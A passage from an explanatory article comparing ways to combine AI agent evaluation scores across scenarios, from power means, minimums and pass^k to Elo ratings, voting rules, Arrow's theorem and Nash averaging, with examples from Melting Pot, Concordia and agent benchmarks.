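With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and it approaches the minimum as p falls further.

Q's score in X is eight times its score in Y. Under a power mean with exponent p, a small improvement in Y therefore raises Q's combined score 8^(1−p) times as much as the same improvement in X. That factor is 1 for the arithmetic mean (p = 1), 2.8 for p = 0.5, 8 for the geometric mean (p = 0) and 64 for the harmonic mean (p = −1). P overtakes R only when the exponent is below about 0.32, so anyone who proposes a power mean also has to justify the exponent.

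*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. Using scores from an earlier study of ten cognitive abilities, GPT-5 gets 58 out of 100 under the arithmetic mean (exponent 1), 16 under the geometric mean (exponent 0), 0 under the harmonic mean (exponent −1), and 24 when the results are averaged over all the exponents.

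The geometric mean of 16 depends on an arbitrary constant. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, which would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth of the full score. With ten abilities, making that substitute a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8, and making it a thousand times larger would roughly double it. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low scores. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30, a change that Fourati simulates, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points and the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

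The geometric mean also doesn't work with negative scores, which the Melting Pot Contest allowed. An evaluator could add 1 to every score, take the geometric mean and subtract 1 again, but this weakens the penalty for inconsistency. P would still have 0.60, while R would rise from 0.58 to 0.62 and overtake P.

Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, so a system without memory cannot make up for it with knowledge. This argument does not easily apply to the contest, where a separate population played each substrate. A penalty for unevenness there has to be justified by what users need.

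Evaluators can also choose the level at which strengths stop making up for weaknesses. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. It takes the arithmetic mean of each harness's relative scores over benchmarks, then the geometric mean over models. A harness can therefore make up for a poor result on one benchmark, but it is penalized if it works badly with one of the models.

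A penalty applied at one level of averaging can miss failures at the level below. The earlier agent that scored 0 among the free riders and 0.2 in another Clean Up scenario, but perfectly in the other 20, has substrate averages of 0.80, 1, 1 and 1. Their geometric mean is 0.946, just below the nested mean of 0.95.

### The minimum and the worst share

The minimum score across scenarios suits someone who expects to face the worst case or cannot accept a result below a certain level. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and gives the example of avoiding casualties in surgery. It reports the minimum alongside the average.

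Average return and worst-scenario return rank Melting Pot's own baselines differently. In the cooking scenarios that Villin and colleagues use, the algorithm V-MPO has the lowest average return of three baselines, at 78.6, compared with 82.4 for an actor-critic agent and 102.3 for OPRE. But V-MPO has the highest return in its worst scenario, at 36.1, compared with 0 for the actor-critic agent and 14.6 for OPRE.

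Villin and colleagues also trained a policy to maximise its worst result over a set of training partners. In the Melting Pot cooking scenarios, it averaged 273.8, with a minimum of 224.9. A policy trained on an even mixture of the same partners averaged 171.8, with a minimum of 106.3. Aiming for a high minimum therefore need not lower the average, at least in a game where both players want to serve as much soup as possible.

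Random error distorts the minimum more than the mean. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.6 in each of ten scenarios, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. (The contest's 80 episodes would give 0.056 if episode scores had a standard deviation of 0.5.) The expected mean is 0.6, but the expected minimum is about 0.52, because the lowest of ten measurements usually has an error that lowers it. With 51 scenarios, the expected minimum is about 0.49.

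This bias lowers the scores of steady agents most. An agent with a true score of 0.53 in one scenario and 0.9 in the other nine has an expected measured minimum of 0.53, because errors of this size almost never push another scenario's score below the weak one's. On average, it would rank ahead of the steady agent, although its true minimum is 0.07 lower.

More episodes reduce the bias. So does averaging over several low scores, a rule known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. If x₍₁₎ is the lowest of N scenario scores, x₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on, the average of the worst share α is

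C_α = (1/k) (x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍ₖ₎), where k = αN

The average of the worst fraction α of scenarios equals the flat mean when α = 1, and the average of the worst k scenarios equals the minimum when k = 1. For the steady agent with ten scenarios, the average of the worst three has an expected value of 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the minimum.

Unlike the minimum, the average over the worst share of results depends on how the scenarios are weighted. When every scenario has equal weight, Q's worst four are the two in Y and any two in X, which average 0.45. R's worst four are all in X and average 0.35, so Q ranks ahead of R. When the two groups have equal weight, the worst half of Q's results is all of Y, which averages 0.10, and the worst half of R's is all of X, which averages 0.35, so R ranks ahead of Q.

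### Hard scenarios and weak agents

All of these rules give extra weight to low scores, and a score may be low because the scenario is hard. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from agents that work alone. It tested 45 combinations of language model and harness on sorting scattered records into folders, with 50 tasks each from meeting notes, issue threads and design proposals. All 45 scored lower on the notes and the threads than on the proposals.

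A simple program that clusters texts by shared words, without a language model, scored 26.9 on the notes, 34.0 on the threads and 71.0 on the proposals. A score of 49 on the notes is therefore well above this baseline, while a score of 75 on the proposals is barely above it. A rule that compares raw scores would treat the notes as the greater weakness.

The choice of scoring rule affects the ranking. Averaged over the harnesses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 71.5 overall and Grok 4.7 scores 69.5. Both do worst on the notes, where Grok leads by 53.2 to 48.8, so Grok ranks higher under the minimum, which excludes Sonnet's ten-point lead on the threads. Sonnet stays ahead under the geometric mean, by 69.1 to 67.5.

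Fourati's second data set, with 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025, is a more extreme case. All four models score lowest on the same set of hard math contest problems, so ranking by the minimum compares them on that benchmark alone. GPT-5.1 has a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 vs. 56.5) but a lower minimum (1.0 vs. 1.6).

A single faulty scenario can also prevent the minimum from ranking agents. If a bug gives every agent 0 in one of 51 scenarios and no score is negative, all the agents tie at 0 under the minimum. Under the flat mean, the bug lowers their averages but barely changes their ranking.

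In games of cooperation, the hardest scenario is often the one with the least cooperative partner, and scoring by the minimum then rewards agents for preparing for that partner. Villin and colleagues use a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The policy they trained on the worst case defected most of the time.

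The payoffs explain this. Compare an agent that always defects with one that cooperates until its partner defects:

| Partner | Always defects | Cooperates until the partner defects | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperates until the other defects | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 | – |
| Largest regret | 6 | 1 | – |

Ranking agents by their minimum score puts the defector ahead because it scores one point higher against another defector, although it scores five points lower with a willing partner. Ranking them by their largest *regret*, the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return in a scenario, reverses the order. An impossible scenario cannot determine the regret ranking, since every agent has a regret of zero there.

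However, evaluators must know the best possible return to calculate regret. Villin and colleagues estimated it in the cooking game by training a separate agent for every scenario. Such agents can fail, as some of Melting Pot's exploiters did, and if the estimate is too low, the regret is too.

Designers who search for worst-case partners also have to exclude useless ones. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a method for training agents against the team-mates that cause them the most regret. The method restricts the search to competent team-mates, because an unrestricted search may produce team-mates that do badly with any partner.

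Taking the minimum also requires scores whose levels are comparable. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests four language models on 900 multi-agent tasks and measures, among other things, how well information survives as agents pass it on and how much leaks from one task to another. GPT 4.1 mini scores 80.3% for durability, where higher is better, and 2.6% for leakage, where lower is better. An evaluator would have to decide how much leakage is as bad as a given loss of information before identifying the model's weakest point. No model leads on every measure, and the paper calls Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the most balanced.

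### A floor in every group

Evaluators can require a minimum score in every group and rank the agents that pass by their average. A high score in one group can then make up for a low score in another only if the low score meets the minimum. They can also set a lower minimum for a harder scenario to account for unequal difficulty.

The level of the floor can decide the winner. R passes a floor of 0.3 and beats P, but it fails a floor of 0.4, so P wins. Agents also get no credit for improvements that leave them below the floor, so Q fails whether it scores 0.10 or 0.29 in Y.

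When many scenarios have a floor, measurement error makes the test much stricter than it looks. Suppose the floor is 0.6 and an agent's true score is 0.65 in each of ten scenarios, with the same error of 0.05 as before. The agent has an 84% chance of passing each scenario, but only an 18% chance of passing all ten. It would need true scores of about 0.73 to pass all ten 95% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running more episodes, or by failing an agent only when its score is clearly below the floor.

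Floors make the most sense where a failure does harm that no success can repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve measures in four categories to assess how dependably agents work. Its overall reliability score is a plain average of three categories (consistency, robustness and predictability). The paper leaves the fourth, safety, out of the average and treats any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average.

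### Subtracting a penalty for spread

A direct way to reward consistency is to subtract a multiple λ of the standard deviation from the mean:

S = F − λσ

Here F is the nested mean and σ is the standard deviation of the group averages. With λ = 2, P's total stays at 0.60, while R's falls to 0.05 and Q's to −0.25.

Under this rule, an agent's total can fall when one of its scores improves. An agent that scores 0.5 in both groups has a total of 0.5. If it raises one score to 0.9, its mean rises to 0.7, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.2, and the total falls to 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.3. A team could therefore raise its total by making its agents play worse in their best substrate.

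Raising a score lowers the total whenever that score is more than σ/λ above the agent's mean. To rule this out for every possible set of scores, λ must be at most 1/√(G − 1). This limit is 0.58 for four groups and 0.14 for 51 scenarios, so the penalty must be weak to be safe for a large suite.

Penalising shortfalls from a fixed standard is better, because raising a score can never lower the total. Suppose the standard is 0.6 and the evaluators subtract twice the average shortfall from the average score. The agent with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. After it raises one score to 0.9, the average shortfall is 0.05 and the total rises to 0.7 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.6.

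A measure of spread alone does not show whether an agent performs well. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, but also for one that always fails. If an agent improves from never succeeding to succeeding in half its runs, its score falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues intend such measures to complement accuracy scores.

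### Success in every trial

Many benchmarks for language-model agents now report the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task, written pass^k. The measure comes from τ-bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated users. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

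C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula assumes earlier trials do not affect later ones. Co-players that remember an agent from earlier episodes would violate this assumption.

The estimate of pass^k is very uncertain when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. Its estimated pass^8 would be 100% after ten successes in ten trials, 20% after nine and 2.2% after eight. These estimates are right on average over many evaluations, but any one can be far off.

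Pass^k rewards consistency across trials of a task, but not across tasks. An agent that always succeeds in half of the scenarios and always fails in the others has an average pass^5 of 50%. An agent that succeeds half of the time in every scenario has the same average success rate, but its pass^5 is 3%. For the same reason, P comes last in the first table. Its chance of three successes in a row is 0.6³ = 0.22 in both groups, while R's is 0.86 in Y and 0.04 in X, for an average of 0.45. An evaluator who wants both kinds of consistency has to apply a second rule across the groups, such as taking the minimum of the two group results, which is 0.22 for P and 0.04 for R.

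A model's successes can be concentrated in some tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, 20 times each. The models dealt with a simulated user who cooperated but revealed some facts only when asked. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. On the tasks it did not always complete, it succeeded in 36% of attempts.

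Kimi-K3's average success rate was 57.4%, but it completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. The two models are 9 percentage points apart on average success and 30 points apart on repeated success. That difference matters to a firm that cannot check each result.

When tasks are hard, pass^k stops distinguishing between agents. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents have a pass^3 of zero on one tier of tasks, and the best score there is 0.111. For graded scores such as returns in a game, evaluators must also choose what counts as success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) requires the lowest of three trial scores to reach 0.75. Thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 produce similar rankings, with Kendall correlations of 0.89 and 0.93 with the original ranking, but at 0.90 the correlation falls to 0.74.

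### How much the ranking changes

A stricter rule may change scores a great deal but barely change their order. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks. In three of these, several checks determine whether an agent has completed a task, and the collection includes each check's result. The researchers could therefore score the same trials in different ways without rerunning the agents. One rule counts a trial as a success only if it passes every check, and another gives credit for the share of checks passed.

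| Benchmark | Agents | Trials that pass every check | Average with partial credit | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.986 |

Scores under the two rules differ most in HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks with about 60 checks each. Agents almost never passed every check, although 8% of trials passed at least four fifths of their checks and still failed under the strict rule. Yet the rank correlations between the two rules are close to 1. With five agents, the correlation is 0.975 if two agents next to each other in the ranking tie under one rule and the order is otherwise the same. The strict rule probably tied two agents near zero rather than reversing any pair.

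Krsteski and colleagues caution that their comparison includes few agents and describes only these runs. Their comparison also concerns checks within a task, where an agent that passes more checks on average will usually pass all of them more often. Scenarios with different co-players, however, may call for opposite behaviour, so agents are more likely to differ in where they are weak. Among the three Melting Pot baselines in the cooking game, ranking by minimum score moved V-MPO from last place to first.

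Ranking teams by their lowest substrate score could also have changed the result of the Melting Pot Contest, whose winner was the worst of eight teams in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other seven teams had their lowest scores on that substrate, the winner would have ranked last.

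## Do rankings and voting methods avoid the problems of averages?

An average depends on how evaluators scale each scenario, and a single very high score can outweigh many poor ones. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using only the order in which the agents finish in each scenario. A lead of 600 points then counts no more than a lead of 0.01, and nobody has to choose a zero point or a range. The organisers of the Concordia Contest ranked their entrants with a method of this kind, and the organisers of the Melting Pot Contest suggested one in hindsight. But evaluators still have to combine the orders from different scenarios, which means deciding how much each scenario counts.

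### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe it in two steps. Before a game between agents i and j, the system uses their ratings r_i and r_j to predict i's chance of winning:

E_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

An agent has a 50% chance against an equal, 64% against an opponent rated 100 points lower, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. After the game, its rating changes in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction:

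new r_i = r_i + K(S − E_ij)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, an agent gains 29 points for beating an opponent rated 400 points higher, but only 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower.

The order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two agents start at 1500, play each other twice and win one game each. The agent that wins first rises to 1516. It then loses 17.5 points in the second game, because it has the higher rating, and finishes at 1498.5, while its opponent finishes at 1501.5. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player whose strength changes, but not for an agent that no longer changes. Evaluators can instead fit such agents' ratings to all the results at once.

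Evaluators can apply Elo to scenarios by treating each scenario as a set of games in which an agent beats every rival with a lower score. The agents don't need to have played each other.

### A fitted rating is also an average

Balduzzi and colleagues show what happens when the ratings have settled. For each agent, the predicted shares of wins against all opponents add up to the same total as the actual shares:

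Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Here p_ij is the share of games that i won against j, and every pair has played the same number of games. If we also count half a win for each agent against itself, the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r_i for every agent, so an agent with more total wins must have a higher rating.

When every agent has played every scenario, an agent's number of wins in a scenario is the number of rivals that finished below it. Fitted Elo ratings therefore put the agents in the same order as their average rank. The ratings are on a different scale, but they still average over scenarios.

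In the example used in earlier sections, P scores 0.60 in all eight scenarios. Q scores 0.80 in the six scenarios of substrate X and 0.10 in the two of substrate Y, while R scores 0.35 in X and 0.95 in Y. Each agent has 16 comparisons with its two rivals. Q wins 12 of them, P 8 and R 4, so fitted ratings centred on 1500 are about 1631 for Q, 1500 for P and 1369 for R. The flat mean gives the same order, also because X has three quarters of the scenarios.

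Q would have the same rating if it had scored −5 in both scenarios of Y. A ranking limits how much an extremely high score can help an agent, but also how much a disastrous one can hurt it.

Ignoring margins also gives chance differences more weight. Suppose two agents' true scores in a scenario differ by 0.01, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The better agent scores higher only about 56% of the time, yet this comparison counts as much as one with a gap of 0.5. A scenario that no agent has learned to play barely affects how agents compare on an average of well-scaled scores, but in a ranking it counts as much as any other scenario, even though chance may decide the order. Evaluators can reduce this effect by treating small differences as ties.

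A rating also depends on which other agents take part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because most of the games that determine A's and C's ratings are against copies of B.

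A single rating for each agent cannot represent a cycle either. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network won 70% of its games against a version that used a policy network. The policy version won every game against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version, although it had won only 30% of their games. Agents that suit different co-players may form similar cycles.

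### The Concordia rankings

Smith and colleagues chose Elo because randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare between scenarios and between agents. Ranking agents within each scenario solves the problem of comparing scores between scenarios, but an agent may still win a comparison by drawing an easier setting. Evaluators therefore have to compare agents under the same settings or average over enough random draws.

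Five entrants and a baseline called rational_agent went on to a final round, in which they played with one another. The final Elo ratings combine both rounds:

| Agent | Place in the first round by Elo | Rating in the final round alone | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 1561 | 1546 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1538 | 1526 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1533 | 1524 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1476 | 1486 |
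| megamind | 1 | 1433 | 1475 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 1459 | 1443 |

These differences are small. Under the final ratings, cgcal has a 53% chance of beating fluffyagent and a 64% chance of beating the baseline. The six ratings in each column average exactly 1500, so they measure how the agents compare with one another, not how well they cooperate. If all six had improved equally, their ratings would have stayed the same.

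To check the Elo ranking, Smith and colleagues also applied three methods from the theory of voting:

- *Copeland's method* counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of comparisons, with half a point for a tie.
- *Ranked Pairs* goes through the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- *Maximal lotteries* give each agent a probability, chosen so that an agent drawn at random has an average majority margin of at least zero against any rival. The iterative version removes the agents with positive probability and repeats the procedure to fill the lower places.

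In the final round, Elo and all three voting methods rank cgcal first, fluffyagent second and loss_aversion_agent third. The voting methods rank megamind fourth, ahead of super_agent and the baseline, but Elo ranks it last. This can happen if megamind beat super_agent and the baseline by narrow majorities and lost heavily to the top three, because Copeland's method counts how many opponents an agent beats, while Elo effectively counts how many times it wins.

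The agreement at the top does not extend to the first round, which had 26 agents. Megamind led under Elo, Copeland and Iterative Maximal Lotteries. Cgcal, the eventual winner, was fourth under Elo and Iterative Maximal Lotteries and tied for second under Copeland, but it was eighth in the published Ranked Pairs table and thirteenth under an experimental method that treats each run as a separate election. It would have missed the final if either of the last two rankings had decided who qualified.

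The Ranked Pairs result is doubtful, however. Megamind has 25 points in the Copeland table, which means it beat all 25 rivals. Given the same data, Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, but the published Ranked Pairs table has megamind tied with super_agent. The 26 scores in that table also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores do. The table may therefore show Copeland scores calculated from differently prepared data.

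The change in co-players probably mattered more than the choice of method. Megamind won the first round under several methods but finished fifth overall. Its developers designed it to choose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground with other agents while still pursuing its own profit. The contest doesn't show whether this difference in strategy explains their results, but a ranking from one set of co-players evidently did not hold with another.

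Smith and colleagues also report that the Elo ratings closely followed the order of the agents' mean scores, as expected if a fitted rating is a kind of average. In a survey after the contest, several teams said frequent changes on the leaderboard had led them to aim for consistent performance instead of occasional high scores. A ranking can therefore encourage consistency even when its formula does not reward it.

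### Would ranking by substrate have helped?

Trivedi and colleagues propose ranking teams by their scores in each substrate but do not specify how to combine the four rankings. The simplest way is to add each team's ranks, so that the lowest total wins.

In the example with P, Q and R, this produces a three-way tie:

| Agent | Place in X | Place in Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 4 |
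| R | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If each scenario, rather than each substrate, has one vote, Q beats both of its rivals by six votes to two. Using ranks therefore doesn't settle how to group the scenarios, and it also makes it harder for P to win. Under a weighted average, P wins if X has between 58% and 71% of the weight. Under majority voting, an agent like P that is second everywhere cannot win with any weights, because Q beats everyone when X has more than half of the weight and R beats everyone when Y does.

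The earlier example with the contest's four substrates shows the same effect. H scores 0.9 in every substrate, while K scores 1.0 in three and 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. L scores 0.9, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.3, and wins under the nested mean.

| Entrant | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory | Sum of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9.5 |
| K | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
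| L | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7.5 |

L no longer wins when the places are summed, because its large leads in Clean Up and Territory count no more than small ones. K wins instead, and H comes last although its scores do not vary at all. H's steady scores do not give it steady places. It is third in two substrates because both rivals did a little or a lot better there.

An uneven team could still have won among the 23 finalists. A team that came first in three substrates and last in the fourth would have a rank sum of 26. It would lose to a team that came sixth in all four (24) but beat one that came seventh in all four (28).

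Even so, the proposal would probably have hurt the leading teams, because a ranking caps the benefit of exceptional scores in a few substrates. The winner's poor result in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have reduced its average only slightly, but it could have lowered its rank by many places if many teams had similar scores there. The published charts cover only the top 12 teams, which is not enough to work out the full ranking.

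Evaluators could favour consistent agents by ranking each agent by its worst place in any scenario. P would then win the first example, because its worst place is second and its rivals' is third. K would win the second example, because H and L both have a third place. As with scores, the preference for consistency comes from taking the worst result.

### Scenarios as voters

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which each task is a voter and its ranking of the agents is a ballot. Tasks can then use different measures of success, such as speed in one and the number of goals in another. Evaluators choose the voting rule based on the properties they want.

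A *Condorcet winner* is an agent that beats every rival in a majority of tasks. In an example with five sports, C beats both A and B in most sports, while A beats only B, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating. This happens, for instance, if C beats each rival in three sports and A beats B in four. A and C then have six wins each, so a method based on total wins ranks them equally. A voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists chooses C.

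Some rules also give the same result when someone adds near-copies of an agent. A third property concerns merging tests. If two separate sets of tasks elect the same agent, *population consistency* guarantees that the combined set elects it too. Lanctot and colleagues compare nine rules, including these four:

| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Resists copies of agents | Population consistency |
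|---|---|---|---|
| Summed ranks (the Borda count) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that names a winner without using chance can both satisfy population consistency and always pick the Condorcet winner when one exists. Maximal lotteries can, because they may return probabilities instead of a single winner. Lanctot and colleagues recommend them for this reason, and because they reveal cycles. In the first round of the Concordia Contest, for example, the entrants super_agent, v2v_agent and cgcal shared the level below megamind, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25. This suggests a cycle, in which each beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

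The choice of voting rule made little difference in the Atari results that Lanctot and colleagues examined, which covered eight learning agents and 54 games. No two games produced the same ranking of the agents, yet all nine rules put an agent called Rainbow first, and only one agent, A3C, changed its position relative to the others. A3C was second under plurality voting, which counts only first places, but fifth under the Borda count and Copeland. It came first in many games but evidently did less well in others.

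The rules differed more in how well they predicted results in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate and make and break alliances. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 games between people, ranked the players using 28,049 of them, and tested how well each rule's ranking predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000. They repeated this with 50 random splits. Copeland had the lowest error and did significantly better than Elo, while the Borda count did significantly worse.

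With balanced data, the Borda count and a fitted Elo rating would have given the same order. But the data contain 52,958 players, most of whom can have met only a few of the others. The difference probably arises because Elo, unlike the Borda count, accounts for the strength of opponents. The test also measures only how well a ranking predicts results among similar players, not which rule best identifies agents that can cope with every kind of partner.

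Some of these rules resist copies of agents, but all of them are affected by copies of tasks because each copy adds a vote. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that evaluators should be able to give important tasks more votes and that a rule which ignores copies would prevent this. As with averages, evaluators still have to decide whether six scenarios on one substrate should get six votes.

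### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant agents

A rule based on rankings can change the order of two agents when another agent is added. In the three-way tie between P, Q and R, suppose that P's developers also enter P2, a slightly worse copy that scores 0.55 everywhere. The order in X is now Q, P, P2, R, and the order in Y is R, P, P2, Q. P's places still sum to 4, but Q and R each drop to fourth in their weak substrate, which raises their sums to 5, so P wins. Q's or R's developers could have broken the tie in their own favour in the same way.

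The Melting Pot Contest counted only each team's best submission, which would have blocked this trick. The Concordia rules disqualified multiple entries by one participant and team entries that overlapped significantly. Such rules can't prevent two teams from independently building similar agents.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no ranking rule can avoid every difficulty of this kind. Applied to evaluations, his theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of three or more agents from each of two or more scenarios and always produce a complete overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

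- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every scenario ranks one agent above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two agents depends only on how the scenarios rank those two, so that a third agent is irrelevant.
- No single scenario determines the overall ranking whatever the others say.

The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because they use more information than rankings do. If evaluators fix the scale in advance, a new entrant cannot change anyone else's average. But they must justify the scale, and if they base its range on the entrants' own scores, a new entrant can change the other averages again. The theorem also does not apply to maximal lotteries, because they return probabilities rather than a ranking, but it does apply once evaluators repeat the procedure to obtain a full ranking.

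This danger depends on how much the agents' ranking differs between scenarios. When ranks are summed, adding an agent can reverse the order of two others only if each beats the other in at least one scenario. That is more likely in an evaluation designed to include scenarios with opposite demands, such as playing with altruists and with free riders, than in one where every scenario tests much the same ability.

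When Lanctot and colleagues added results for a human player and a random agent to the Atari data, the relative order of the original eight agents hardly changed under the voting rules.

### Using a game to set the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to set the weights without asking anyone to judge the tasks. In their game, one player picks an agent and the other picks a task, each at random with probabilities they choose. The first player receives the agent's score on that task, and the second loses the same amount. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The task player's equilibrium probabilities become the task weights, and an agent's *Nash average* is its mean score under those weights.

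Suppose only Q and R take part, and the tasks are the substrates X and Y. The first player picks Q if X has most of the weight and R if Y does. The task player does best with 65% on X and 35% on Y, where both agents average 0.558. Adding copies of the scenarios in X splits the same 65% among more scenarios, so the two agents stay tied, whereas a flat mean would shift towards Q with every copy.

If P also enters, its steady 0.60 is the best result the first player can guarantee. The task player can hold the first player to 0.60 with any weight on X between 58% and 71%, the range in which no agent beats P. When several sets of weights qualify, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one. If the two substrates are the tasks, that is 58% on X, where R ties with P at 0.60. If the eight scenarios are separate tasks, equal weights would put 75% on X, so the most even choice within the range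 is 71%, where Q ties with P. Balduzzi and colleagues present their method as unaffected by copies of tasks. That holds for the two-agent example, but here, where the equilibrium is not unique, the number of scenarios determines whether R or Q shares first place with P.

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging may ignore most of the data. With the eight Atari agents, it put all the weight on 4 of the 54 games (Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture) and produced a four-way tie for first place. After they added the human player and the random agent, it again used four games, but only Breakout was among the original four. In AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, although GPT-4 ranked first in every task except web shopping and came first under every voting rule.

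In all three cases, the number of tasks with any weight equals the number of agents tied for first place. This is typical of games with a unique equilibrium. If the same were true of the Melting Pot Contest, at most 23 of the 51 scenarios could have had any weight, because only 23 teams took part.

The method does not avoid the problem of scale either. With raw Atari scores, it would have put all the weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. Lanctot and colleagues therefore first rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1, as Balduzzi and colleagues had done. The weights can also jump when the scores change only slightly.

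Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. They applied the method to 20 agents and 54 Atari games and found that human players tied with the best programs. In their view, programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. Nash averaging is a useful check on claims of overall superiority, but it is less useful to someone who knows which tasks matter in practice, because its weights are chosen to be as hard as possible for the best agents.

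Nash averaging works only for games between two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any number of players and to interests that partly coincide. The paper gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's comparisons of answers from two language models. One could treat it as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the question.

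Their method uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of choices. Under this distribution, no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. The rating of a choice a′ for player p is the average amount that p would gain by switching to it:

r_p(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) [G_p(a′, a_−p) − G_p(a)]

Here σ(a) is the probability of the combination a, G_p is the player's payoff, and a_−p is the other players' choices. Ratings are never above zero, because no switch is profitable at an equilibrium. Many equilibria may exist, so Marris and colleagues choose the one that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible. They fix the ratings of the choices that keep that gain from being any smaller, then repeat this for the rest. The resulting ratings are unique, and adding copies of an agent or a task does not change them.

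In the game between agents and tasks, P has a deviation rating of 0, and Q and R both have −0.042. The method again puts 65% of the weight on X. With those weights, Q and R average 0.558 and P averages 0.60. The result is the same for two substrates and for eight scenarios, and P no longer shares first place. P wins because no choice of weights can lower its score and because that score is high enough. If P had scored 0.55 everywhere, Q and R would have tied for first and P would have come last.

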